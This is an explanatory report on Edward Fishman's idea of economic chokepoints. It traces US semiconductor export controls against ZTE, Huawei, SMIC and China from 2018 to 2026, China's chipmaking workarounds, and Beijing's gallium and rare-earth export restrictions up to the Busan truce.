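# Edward Fishman on China's counter-chokepoints and the limits of export controls

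## What Fishman means by a chokepoint, and how the US used chips as one from 2018 to 2022

Edward Fishman is an American writer on economic warfare and a former US sanctions official. His best-known work is *Chokepoints* (2025), a history of how Washington learned to use the dollar and advanced technology as weapons against Iran, Russia and China. Since 2018 the US has tried to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. It has done this through export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a government licence to do so. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and restricting minerals that other countries need. The most important of these are the rare earths, 17 metallic elements, several of which are used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Fishman thinks the US still has the stronger weapons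 but has used them carelessly. US policy remains unsettled as of December 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of December 2, describes US technology controls as standing between a transactional approach to China and tougher enforcement.

Fishman came to the subject through sanctions on banks and oil. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Edward Fishman*, his official biography, lists his government service between 2011 and 2017. He worked at the Treasury for the official in charge of sanctions policy, then at the State Department on Iran sanctions during the nuclear negotiations. After Russia moved against Ukraine in 2014, he helped design the sanctions on Russia and negotiate them with other governments. He now directs the Council's Greenberg Center for Geoeconomics and teaches at Columbia University. He left government before the first chip measures, so he writes about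 the China policy as a historian rather than as someone who helped make it.

### Three tests for a chokepoint

The idea predates Fishman's book. He cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence" dealt with how states exploit the hubs of global networks. On the legal-affairs podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Anderson and Fishman, 2025), Fishman defined a chokepoint as a part of the world economy that one state dominates and that has very few substitutes. After China had shown what it could do with rare earths, his *Foreign Affairs* essay *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) listed three conditions: a single country or a coalition of close allies must have a dominant share of the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and closing the chokepoint must do far more harm to the target than to whoever closes it.

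Fishman thinks a chokepoint requires a market share close to monopoly. Nvidia, the Californian chip designer, has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, by his figures, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. The US import market is the world's biggest, as Donald Trump said when he announced tariffs on nearly every country in April 2025, but it takes only about 13 percent of world imports, too little to qualify. An average country shut out of the US would still have 87 percent of its export market, while a manufacturer cut off from Chinese refining would be left with about a tenth of world supply. Fishman says this partly explains why Brazil and China set records for total exports in 2025 despite losing sales in the US.

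A dominant market share is not enough to create a chokepoint, and Fishman uses medical masks as his example. In January 2020 the US bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American factories met less than a tenth of demand. When the coronavirus spread, Beijing kept masks for its own population and American shelves emptied. By summer there were enough masks for states and cities to require them, and within a year of the outbreak US factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Masks are simple and need little capital to make, so China's large share gave it power over the US for only a few months. A rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that the US can break China's hold on the supply chain in two years. Fishman points out that even on that timetable, the US would be exposed for a long time.

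Canada's dependence on the US appears to meet the first two tests for a chokepoint, but it fails the third. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the US and cannot move its pipelines. But American refineries and power grids run partly on Canadian supply, and Fishman cites an estimate by the economist David Henderson that a 25 percent tariff would cost about $700 per American household. Washington exempted most Canadian goods. Rare earths easily pass the third test. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024, while US Geological Survey researchers estimate that losing 30 percent of the US supply of neodymium, a rare earth, would cut American output by more than $600 billion.

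The essay contains no comparable calculation for chips, and it is less clear that they would do as well. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022. That figure reflects both China's dependence and the business Nvidia stood to lose, and Nvidia's share price fell when the first restrictions came out. The harm to China may still have been much greater, and Fishman asserts that it was, but he does not calculate it.

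### ZTE, 2018

ZTE became the first Chinese company to face the full force of the chip chokepoint because it lied to the US government. It was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, with 75,000 employees, and Fortune (2018) listed Qualcomm's chips and Google's mobile operating system among the American products it needed. In 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations of US export rules, in a case that covered sales to Iran and North Korea, and agreed to penalties of about $1.19 billion. It also accepted a seven-year ban on receiving US goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, suspended the ban on condition of good conduct.

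ZTE had told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it was disciplining 39 employees and officials. According to the bureau's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), the company had not sent the letters of reprimand, and all but one of the 39 had received their bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk a ban over a few letters and bonuses, since the ban "would effectively destroy the Company". The bureau imposed the ban in April 2018.

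ZTE's forecast was about right. On May 10 the company said it had suspended all its major operations, Fortune reported. According to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, ZTE could not simply switch suppliers because international telecommunications standards specify many American chips and nobody else made a workable equivalent. On May 13 Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, were working to get ZTE back into business, since "too many jobs in China" were at stake. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, later wrote that Xi had raised the matter by phone and said he would be indebted to Trump for relief, according to Zheng in the *South China Morning Post*. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban. The new settlement allowed the bureau to impose a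 $400 million penalty and a ten-year ban if ZTE committed another breach.

Fishman takes the ZTE episode as proof that Washington could bring a major Chinese company to the edge of collapse within weeks, and he later cites it as a model for deterrence. CSIS draws a different but compatible lesson, that in April 2018 China's leaders began treating chips as a matter of national security rather than mainly an economic one. Three months later, the newspaper of China's science ministry ran a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them in semiconductors. In April 2020, Xi told a Communist Party commission that China should make international production chains more dependent on itself, so that it could deter others by threatening to cut off supply. CSIS admits that the evidence on Chinese leaders' thinking is indirect. It also notes that China had sought self-sufficiency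 in chips since at least 2015, so in its reading ZTE made an existing goal more urgent.

### Huawei and the foreign factory

Huawei was a larger target, and the US could not simply repeat what it had done to ZTE. The Trump administration feared that Huawei's equipment would become the backbone of the world's 5G mobile networks and let Beijing spy on other countries or switch off their infrastructure. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence.

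After May 2019, an American company that made a phone processor in Texas needed a licence to sell it to Huawei, because the sale was an export. But Huawei's own design arm, HiSilicon, could design the processor with American software and pay TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, to make it in Taiwan. Because no American goods were then shipped to Huawei, the listing did not cover the sale, even though TSMC's factories relied on American machines. In an extract from his book in The Wire China, Fishman judges that the 2019 listing "hardly made a dent" in Huawei's business. It did hurt chipmakers that had built their factories in the US, since rivals manufacturing abroad could keep selling to Huawei.

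Commerce officials closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and was originally for things like missile parts. The rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, even if the goods contain nothing American. The Commerce Department announced the version of May 15, 2020 in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. It covered designs that Huawei and its listed affiliates produced with certain US software, and chips that foreign factories made to those designs on certain US equipment. A factory that knew its chips were going to Huawei now needed an American licence. Factories had 120 days to deliver chips already in production.

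Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign-made chips developed or produced from US software or technology whenever a listed Huawei company was the buyer, the intermediary or the end user. It also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list.

The rule forced TSMC to choose between Huawei and American technology. Huawei was its second-largest customer after Apple and brought in more than 15 percent of its revenue, but TSMC could not run its advanced factories without American tools and software, so it gave up Huawei. Fishman calls the rule "the secondary sanctions of export controls", by analogy with a method he knew from Iran. In the podcast interview *How Economic Warfare Impacts Energy*, he tells Bordoff that a primary sanction stops American banks from dealing with an Iranian bank, while a secondary sanction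 threatens to cut off dollar access for any foreign bank that deals with it.

Fishman's first test is a little harder to apply to the whole semiconductor supply chain, where the book extract puts the American share of value at 39 percent, against 6 percent for Chinese firms. That is a lead, but far below 90 percent. The chokepoint lies in narrower layers, such as design software and certain machines, where a factory has no alternative to American suppliers. Whether "chips" are a chokepoint therefore depends a good deal on how one defines the market, and Fishman's essay uses a definition that favours his case by citing Nvidia's share.

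CSIS says the restrictions devastated Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon and forced it out of the market for several years, though Huawei later recovered. The restrictions also changed British policy. Britain had resisted pressure from Trump himself to keep Huawei out of its 5G network, but within days of the May 2020 rule it opened an emergency review, because nobody could be sure that Huawei would still be able to maintain its equipment. In July, two weeks after China imposed a security law on Hong Kong, Britain banned Huawei from the network, at a cost of about £2 billion.

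Fishman sees a weakness in export controls. Like sanctions, they rely on compliance staff at companies, rather than governments, to carry them out. Banks learned to take sanctions seriously after 2014, when the US fined the French bank BNP Paribas about $9 billion, roughly a year's profit. Chip companies have not faced a comparable fine, he told Anderson, and China is a giant market for them. He also doubts that Washington would find it easy to fine an industry it had just voted to support with $52 billion.

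### October 2022

The Huawei rules named a company and its affiliates. On October 7, 2022 the Biden administration applied the same machinery to a country. CSIS describes four cuts, each meant to block the way round the one before:

- **AI chips.** Sellers needed a licence, which they could expect the government to refuse, for any chip above a set performance. CSIS gives the threshold as 300 trillion operations a second combined with a data link of 600 gigabytes a second, a pairing meant to catch chips for large data centres and spare those for game consoles.
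- **Chip design.** The foreign direct product rule stopped factories anywhere from making such chips for Chinese designers, because the factories used American software and equipment.
- **Chipmaking machines.** China could not simply manufacture the chips at home, since its advanced factories lost access to American tools.
- **Parts for those machines.** Chinese firms trying to build their own tools lost the American components.

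The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set the thresholds for factories by process node, the label for a generation of chipmaking, where a smaller number of nanometres usually means a better chip. The rules covered plants making advanced logic chips (mainly processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and storage memory of 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau would judge those for foreign-owned plants in China case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants develop or make chips, which mattered because the machines need constant attention from their suppliers' engineers.

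The controls covered all of China because targeting individual buyers had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university that built supercomputers. The university kept building them with the banned processors, which it got through shell companies. China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military made it even harder to enforce a distinction between civilian and military buyers.

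### Why he calls it attrition

Fishman classifies economic pressure by its aim. Stigmatization signals disapproval, with little expectation of changing much. Attrition weakens a rival by denying it technology, capital or markets. Coercion tries to change another government's policy, either by deterring it from taking a step or by compelling it to reverse one. These aims can require opposite policies. Fishman argues that if the US wants to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by threatening economic harm, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold off on carrying out the threat. But if it wants to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut China off from that technology now.

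Fishman classes the chip controls of both the Trump and Biden administrations as attrition because they aimed to contain China's technological capabilities rather than change Beijing's behavior. In an interview, *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft* (Folkman, 2026), he says that earlier, when he was in government, a proposal to hold back another country's development for its own sake "would be shot down". Sanctions then were meant to penalize a country's behavior and were lifted if that behavior changed. According to the book extract, the officials who targeted Huawei did not expect Xi to change course and made little effort to give him a way out.

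The label fits the 2022 controls better than the earlier measures. CSIS notes that earlier controls had let China advance as long as it stayed behind, with Washington raising the permitted level every few years. The Biden administration meant to freeze that level so the gap would widen, and to push the most advanced Chinese factories back from where they already were. The ZTE ban, by contrast, was a punishment, and Trump traded it away. Fishman told Folkman that frustration over Xi's retreat from trade commitments drove the 2019 Huawei listing, and that much of Trump's first term went into pursuing a trade deal. Bolton writes in his memoir that Xi asked for relief for Huawei too, in June 2019, as though it were still open to bargaining. By October 2022, the stated aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible", in the words of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. No Chinese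 concession on trade or anything else would have met that aim, so there was little left to bargain over.

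## Huawei, SMIC and whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, 2019 to 2026

In August 2023, ten months after the October 2022 controls, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that could connect to 5G networks. The controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making processors like its main one. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, examined the processor with Bloomberg News and found that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had made it at 7 nanometres. Before then, Huawei had reportedly run out of its stock of TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in 2022, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, and its 5G phone business had collapsed.

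### How SMIC reached 7 nanometres

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned plate onto coated silicon, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. After a diplomatic campaign by the first Trump administration, ASML did not get a licence to sell them to China. SMIC has the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which chipmakers normally use for chips of 28 to 14 nanometres. To make finer chips, SMIC uses multi-patterning, which exposes the same silicon several times so that a few coarse patterns combine into a dense one.

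The method works, but it is expensive. CSIS estimates that SMIC may need three or four exposures where an EUV machine could use fewer, so each machine turns out fewer chips and needs more power and maintenance. More chips also come out faulty, and CSIS says the yield, or share of chips that work, could be as low as 15 percent. TSMC had been making 7-nanometre chips in bulk since 2019, which put SMIC four to five years behind.

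Politicians in Washington drew opposite conclusions from the phone. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led a letter saying that the reports suggested a breach of US rules and that the Bureau of Industry and Security could not enforce them. The letter called for a full blockade of Huawei and SMIC. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale. CSIS leaned towards Raimondo's view and thought the phone might make up only a small fraction of Huawei's shipments.

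The doubters seem to have been wrong about volume. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council and is now Fishman's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, firmly supports the controls. Yet he said in 2025, on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that China was making more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. SMIC may well lose money on them, but that matters less if the government is willing to pay.

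Paul Triolo, an analyst who studies the Chinese industry from the companies' side, was not surprised by the phone. In CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, he attributes it to "adept adjustments" by Chinese firms after October 2022. But the adjustments had begun by July 2022, when SMIC was already making small numbers of 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin-mining machines. So the October rules cannot have caused the breakthrough, although the earlier measures against Huawei and SMIC may have helped cause it.

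### Fishman on adaptation

Fishman has said little about this episode. His *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions neither Huawei nor SMIC. In the *Lawfare* interview he brings up Huawei mainly as the first target of the foreign direct product rule, and SMIC does not come up. He does have a general account of how countries respond to economic pressure, and SMIC is a good test of it.

Fishman argues that a country starts adapting as soon as a sanction or export control takes effect, by finding workarounds, looking for other suppliers and investing in making the goods itself. Some governments are becoming professional about this, and he notes that a leading Russian university now offers a master's degree in sanctions evasion. American officials tend to be cautious and tighten restrictions a little at a time, pausing to see the effects. Fishman thinks this is usually a mistake because the target uses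 the pauses to adapt, so "pressure doesn't increase proportionally; at best, it plateaus".

SMIC had time to adapt before broader controls arrived. When the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in 2020, it said it would presumptively refuse licences only for items uniquely required to make chips of 10 nanometres and below. DUV machines also make older chips, so SMIC could keep its main tool. The United States imposed broader limits on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to strong controls of their own in 2023. By then SMIC had worked out how to make 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines.

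The US and the Netherlands blocked the supply of EUV machines before China had any, and China still has no substitute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, think Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. The EUV case fits Fishman's preference for acting early and all at once. But EUV machines are also much harder to build than anything else on the list, and McGuire calls chipmaking tools the most complicated machines on earth. China might have failed to copy EUV machines under any schedule of controls.

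The most recent tightening, in November 2026, dealt with Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips and were instead renting time on them in foreign data centres on a large scale. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 is a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

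The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends licensing to chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Washington began controlling access to the chips over the internet four years after it controlled the chips themselves, the sort of delay Fishman complains about.

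### Companies as enforcers

Fishman's other explanation for leaks is that nobody has frightened chip companies the way the BNP Paribas fine frightened banks. In his *Lawfare* interview with Anderson, he said that people like Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would have to believe that violations put their companies' financial results at risk before chip companies would be effective "infantry" in American economic wars. Chip companies also haven't built the compliance departments that banks have, so even a willing company might miss violations.

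How Huawei got its AI chips offers some support for this. McGuire says that TSMC made many of the Ascend 910B processors, which then reached Huawei illegally. Nvidia's own case became public in late 2026, when lawmakers were asking about its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and about Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He said Nvidia did not know. At a Senate hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could hold sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

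Nvidia has started to act more like a bank that fears a penalty. In November it announced a board committee to monitor export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). It has also lost more than $2 trillion in market value since a peak in October, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That loss is far larger than any fine, but it is hard to say how much of it has to do with smuggling. BNP Paribas paid a penalty for a specific offence, so other banks could see exactly what to avoid. A congressional committee cannot impose that sort of penalty, though it can embarrass a company.

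### Taiwan and the decision to sell

Enforcement only makes sense if Washington wants China to go without the chips, and Fishman doubts that it has decided whether it does. He illustrates the choice with Taiwan, where deterrence calls for keeping China dependent and attrition calls for cutting it off now. He thinks waiting until a war has started would be the worst choice for attrition, because denial takes too long to matter unless the fighting drags on.

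Fishman sees both strategies in the second Trump administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other hawks wanted tighter restrictions to slow Chinese AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell China enough American chips to get it "addicted" to them. Fishman thinks either strategy could be right, depending on the goal, but he objects to switching between them without choosing one.

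In July 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a less powerful chip, in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. In December he approved the H200, with the US taking 25 percent. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. Fishman links the easing partly to China's restrictions on minerals.

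A January 2026 rule put the H200 decision into effect, letting officials judge applications case by case and capping exports to China at half of US sales. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that this could mean about 890,000 chips and warned of a serious boost to China's most advanced AI work. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favours technology exports, was less concerned. It argued that China would be getting good American technology but not the best, because the H200 belongs to a generation from 2022 and Nvidia had since moved on to better chips.

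Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but most of the chips never reached mainland China. The Chinese government restricted imports to reduce dependence on the US, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

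This is a problem for Lutnick's argument and for the deterrence half of Fishman's dilemma, because the US can only make China dependent if China accepts it. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government saw the risk of depending on them.

Selling chips also gives the US fairly weak leverage over the buyer. An H200 in a Chinese data centre keeps working after the US stops selling, so the effects of a cut-off would build slowly as the chips aged and demand grew. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia could lose access overnight. If the goal were deterrence, rented computing would arguably be the best kind of dependence to encourage, but the November 2026 rule restricts it. The rule makes more sense as attrition. Within a year, the administration had approved large chip sales to China and then moved to limit Chinese use of chips elsewhere.

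### How far behind China is in 2026

In November 2025, Fishman and Gewirtz (2025) wrote in *How to Win the Economic War with China*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the US had produced 25 times more high-end AI chips than China that year. The figure matches the ratio between two numbers McGuire was using around the same time: Huang's statement that Nvidia would make 5 million AI chips in 2025, and the Commerce Department's estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000.

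The second number was probably too low, or at least left out much of what Huawei had to sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Some of these contained processors made by TSMC, so the sales don't measure SMIC's output. For all of 2026, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips, compared with about 6 million from Nvidia. By number of chips, the lead is now closer to four to one than 25 to one, though this compares two companies rather than two countries.

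Huawei trails Nvidia by more in chip performance than in the number of chips it makes. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of the B300. Somala and Bye multiply the gap in numbers by the gap in performance and find that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Fishman and Gewirtz used the same number to describe something else. Their claim is out of date as worded, but it is still about right as a description of the American lead.

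The Ascend 950 is also weaker by this measure than the 910C, which Epoch AI rates at about three-quarters of an H100. McGuire had predicted such a drop based on Huawei's published plans, suggesting that the 910C packaged two processors together and its successor might have only one. Huawei designed its new chips to do well at the low-precision arithmetic that AI increasingly uses, so a single figure may somewhat understate their performance.

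Huawei's plans show how much it has to work around SMIC's limits. It can make larger chips, but these have more defects. It can stack processors, but that won't reach the Ascend line until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to do the same with better silicon. It can also connect more chips. Nvidia connects 72 in its fastest unit, while Huawei plans to connect 8,192, with slower links over longer distances. McGuire concedes that Huawei may be able to combine its chips without much loss, but says it would still need to make enough of them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030.

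*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their central estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate, so even the top of the range would be a small fraction of it.

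Fishman and Gewirtz also noted that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had to delay a model in 2025 because it lacked chips. China was still short of chips in 2026. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

An H200 is at least as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong held more than half as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Beijing was prepared to give that up, at least for a while, to protect its own industry.

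### What China would have built anyway

China was trying to make its own chips before the US restricted ZTE and Huawei, so the controls don't explain everything SMIC has done. Their clearest effect was on SMIC's customers. In 2019 Huawei designed what McGuire describes as, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. Huawei had little reason to accept SMIC's lower yields while it could use TSMC, but after 2020 it lost that option and had to rely on SMIC.

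Triolo sees this across the industry. More Chinese design firms have lost access to foreign factories, so their future now depends on how fast Chinese factories and toolmakers improve. He reports that these companies would rather have stayed in the global industry. They are trying to build production lines without Western equipment because they fear future controls, and the government is pushing them to share research and work together on lithography. This strongly supports Fishman's claim that controls prompt domestic investment. Triolo adds that Chinese firms have become wary of publicizing their successes, which could invite more restrictions, so outsiders may be underestimating their progress.

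China's greater effort has not so far given it better AI chips than it would otherwise have had. McGuire says Huawei made no AI chips between losing TSMC and 2024, and the one it then produced was substantially worse. From the two companies' published plans, he calculates that Nvidia's 2027 chip would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's, so Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia's output. Assuming fairly generous yields, that would require 11 million wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips), while TSMC's entire production is 17 million a year. The calculation also assumes that both companies make only their best chips, which he admits is probably wrong, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters.

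McGuire helped run the policy he is defending, and Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips. Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which is very hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. McGuire thinks Washington encouraged such claims by letting companies sell China only chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, because Nvidia could then sell more by praising Huawei's chips.

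Huang's better argument, reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), is that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected business at home. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up China would be "a disservice to our country". ITIF likewise wrote that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted". The argument has some merit, because Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips may buy Huawei's instead, and the revenue pays for Huawei's next design.

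But Beijing put up its own barrier to the H200 after Washington lifted the American one, which suggests that American controls are no longer what protects Huawei. China's leaders might have done this anyway once Huawei had something to sell. Or they may have concluded from the ZTE and Huawei cases that they should never rely on American chips again, in which case the controls did speed up the drive for self-sufficiency, and selling chips now will do little to slow it.

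## China's mineral restrictions, from gallium in 2023 to rare earths in 2025 and 2026

In July 2023, nine months after Washington imposed broad chip controls, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a government licence. Gallium is used in radar, power electronics and light-emitting diodes, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. Armed forces care most about gallium nitride, a gallium compound. CSIS's *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* quotes a Raytheon executive who calls it foundational to nearly all of the company's most advanced defence technology.

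China probably restricted gallium exports in 2023 in response to American, Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines, according to CSIS's *Understanding China's Gallium Sanctions*. It had also blocked rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. But gallium was an odd choice because other countries can produce it. CSIS suggests that Beijing may have deliberately sent a weak signal to save face without provoking more restrictions.

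### From licences to a ban

On December 3, 2024 China went further, banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and beginning stricter reviews of graphite exports. The same notice barred sales to the American military of any "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. On February 4, 2025, in response to new US tariffs, China required licences for five more minerals, including tungsten, according to ORF America's *China’s Critical Mineral Export Controls*. On April 4 it extended the requirement to seven rare earths.

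Most of these measures are licensing rules rather than bans, which gives Beijing more control than the legal form suggests. Officials can approve one shipment, delay another and refuse a third without announcing a change of policy. Applicants also have to explain who will use the material and for what. An episode of the Sinica Podcast with three analysts of the Chinese economy describes the system as a form of surveillance, since it shows Beijing how foreign supply chains work and where pressure would hurt.

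European companies' experience suggests that officials use this information. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, finds that Beijing seems to approve enough rare earths to keep factories running but not enough for them to build up stocks. Without stocks, a company would have to shut down within weeks or months if the approvals stopped. Arms makers have had more trouble getting licences.

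### Tariffs against rare earths

Soon after announcing his worldwide tariffs in April 2025, Trump raised the rate on Chinese goods to 145 percent. Fishman and Gewirtz think he misread the US trade deficit with China, which was nearly $300 billion in 2024. Because the US bought so much more than it sold, he assumed that it could always impose more tariffs than China could. Treasury Secretary Bessent conceded that the tariffs were "the equivalent of an embargo". American share prices plunged, and the administration soon dropped the tariffs. Over the following months, Chinese exporters found new markets for more than 80 percent of the goods they had previously sold to the US.

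Fishman argues that the American import market was never a chokepoint, because it is too small a share of world imports. Rare earths were a chokepoint, and the effects of China's restrictions showed within weeks. Ford stopped its Explorer assembly line in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets for parts such as brakes, steering and power seats. The magnets cost perhaps a few dollars in a vehicle that sells for about $40,000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *For Critical Minerals, Money Isn’t the Problem. Commitment Is*. Raytheon had to look for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk cruise missiles.

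Fishman says these shortages made the administration rush into negotiations, where it agreed to reduce tariffs in return for a suspension of the rare-earth restrictions. It's hard to tell how much the shortages contributed to that retreat. In their article, Fishman and Gewirtz say Trump dropped the tariffs because of the falling stock market and fears of a recession, and those pressures would have existed even without Chinese controls.

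"Suspension" also overstates what China did in the spring. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, finds that Beijing never reversed the April controls. It increased exports again after almost halting them, but still required licences. Teer also notes that in April Beijing had cut supplies to almost every country, not only the one that had imposed the tariffs.

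The autumn episode is better evidence for Fishman's argument. After the US Commerce Department tightened export rules, China announced much broader controls on October 9. They would have required licences for five more rare earths and, more importantly, for foreign-made parts containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. A European company sending such a part to Ukraine would have needed permission from Beijing.

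Washington had used the same method against Huawei through its foreign direct product rule. The Chinese version would have covered a very wide range of goods because so many components contain small amounts of rare earths, and it isn't clear how officials would have traced them all.

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then admitted that it was "not sustainable". Washington withdrew its new export rules, and Fishman notes that it also began easing limits on Nvidia's chips. Some officials already wanted to sell China more chips, so the minerals were not the only reason for the easing. But Washington withdrew the export rules in a direct exchange, which meant Beijing had got it to reverse a technology control and not just a tariff.

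### What the Busan truce left in force

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. China postponed the October rules and suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. The White House said China had also promised the "de facto removal" of all its mineral controls since 2023, through general licences that would each cover many shipments. According to Teer, China never publicly announced that it would suspend or remove the older controls, and it has approved far fewer general licences than the White House implied.

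| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US, December 2024 | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use sales to the US military, December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for five minerals including tungsten, February 2025 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
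| Five more rare earths and foreign-made goods, October 2025 | On hold until January 10, 2027 |

Fishman and Gewirtz concluded in November 2025 that the truce had given Beijing the upper hand, because China had kept its ability to restrict mineral exports and promised not to use it as long as it approved of US behavior. They feared that this would let Beijing veto ordinary American policies, such as supporting Taiwan or penalizing China for helping Russia. Opinion Global's *The Fault Lines in China's Power* argues that in the following months the administration did reduce its support for Taiwan, and also loosened technology controls, to avoid another confrontation.

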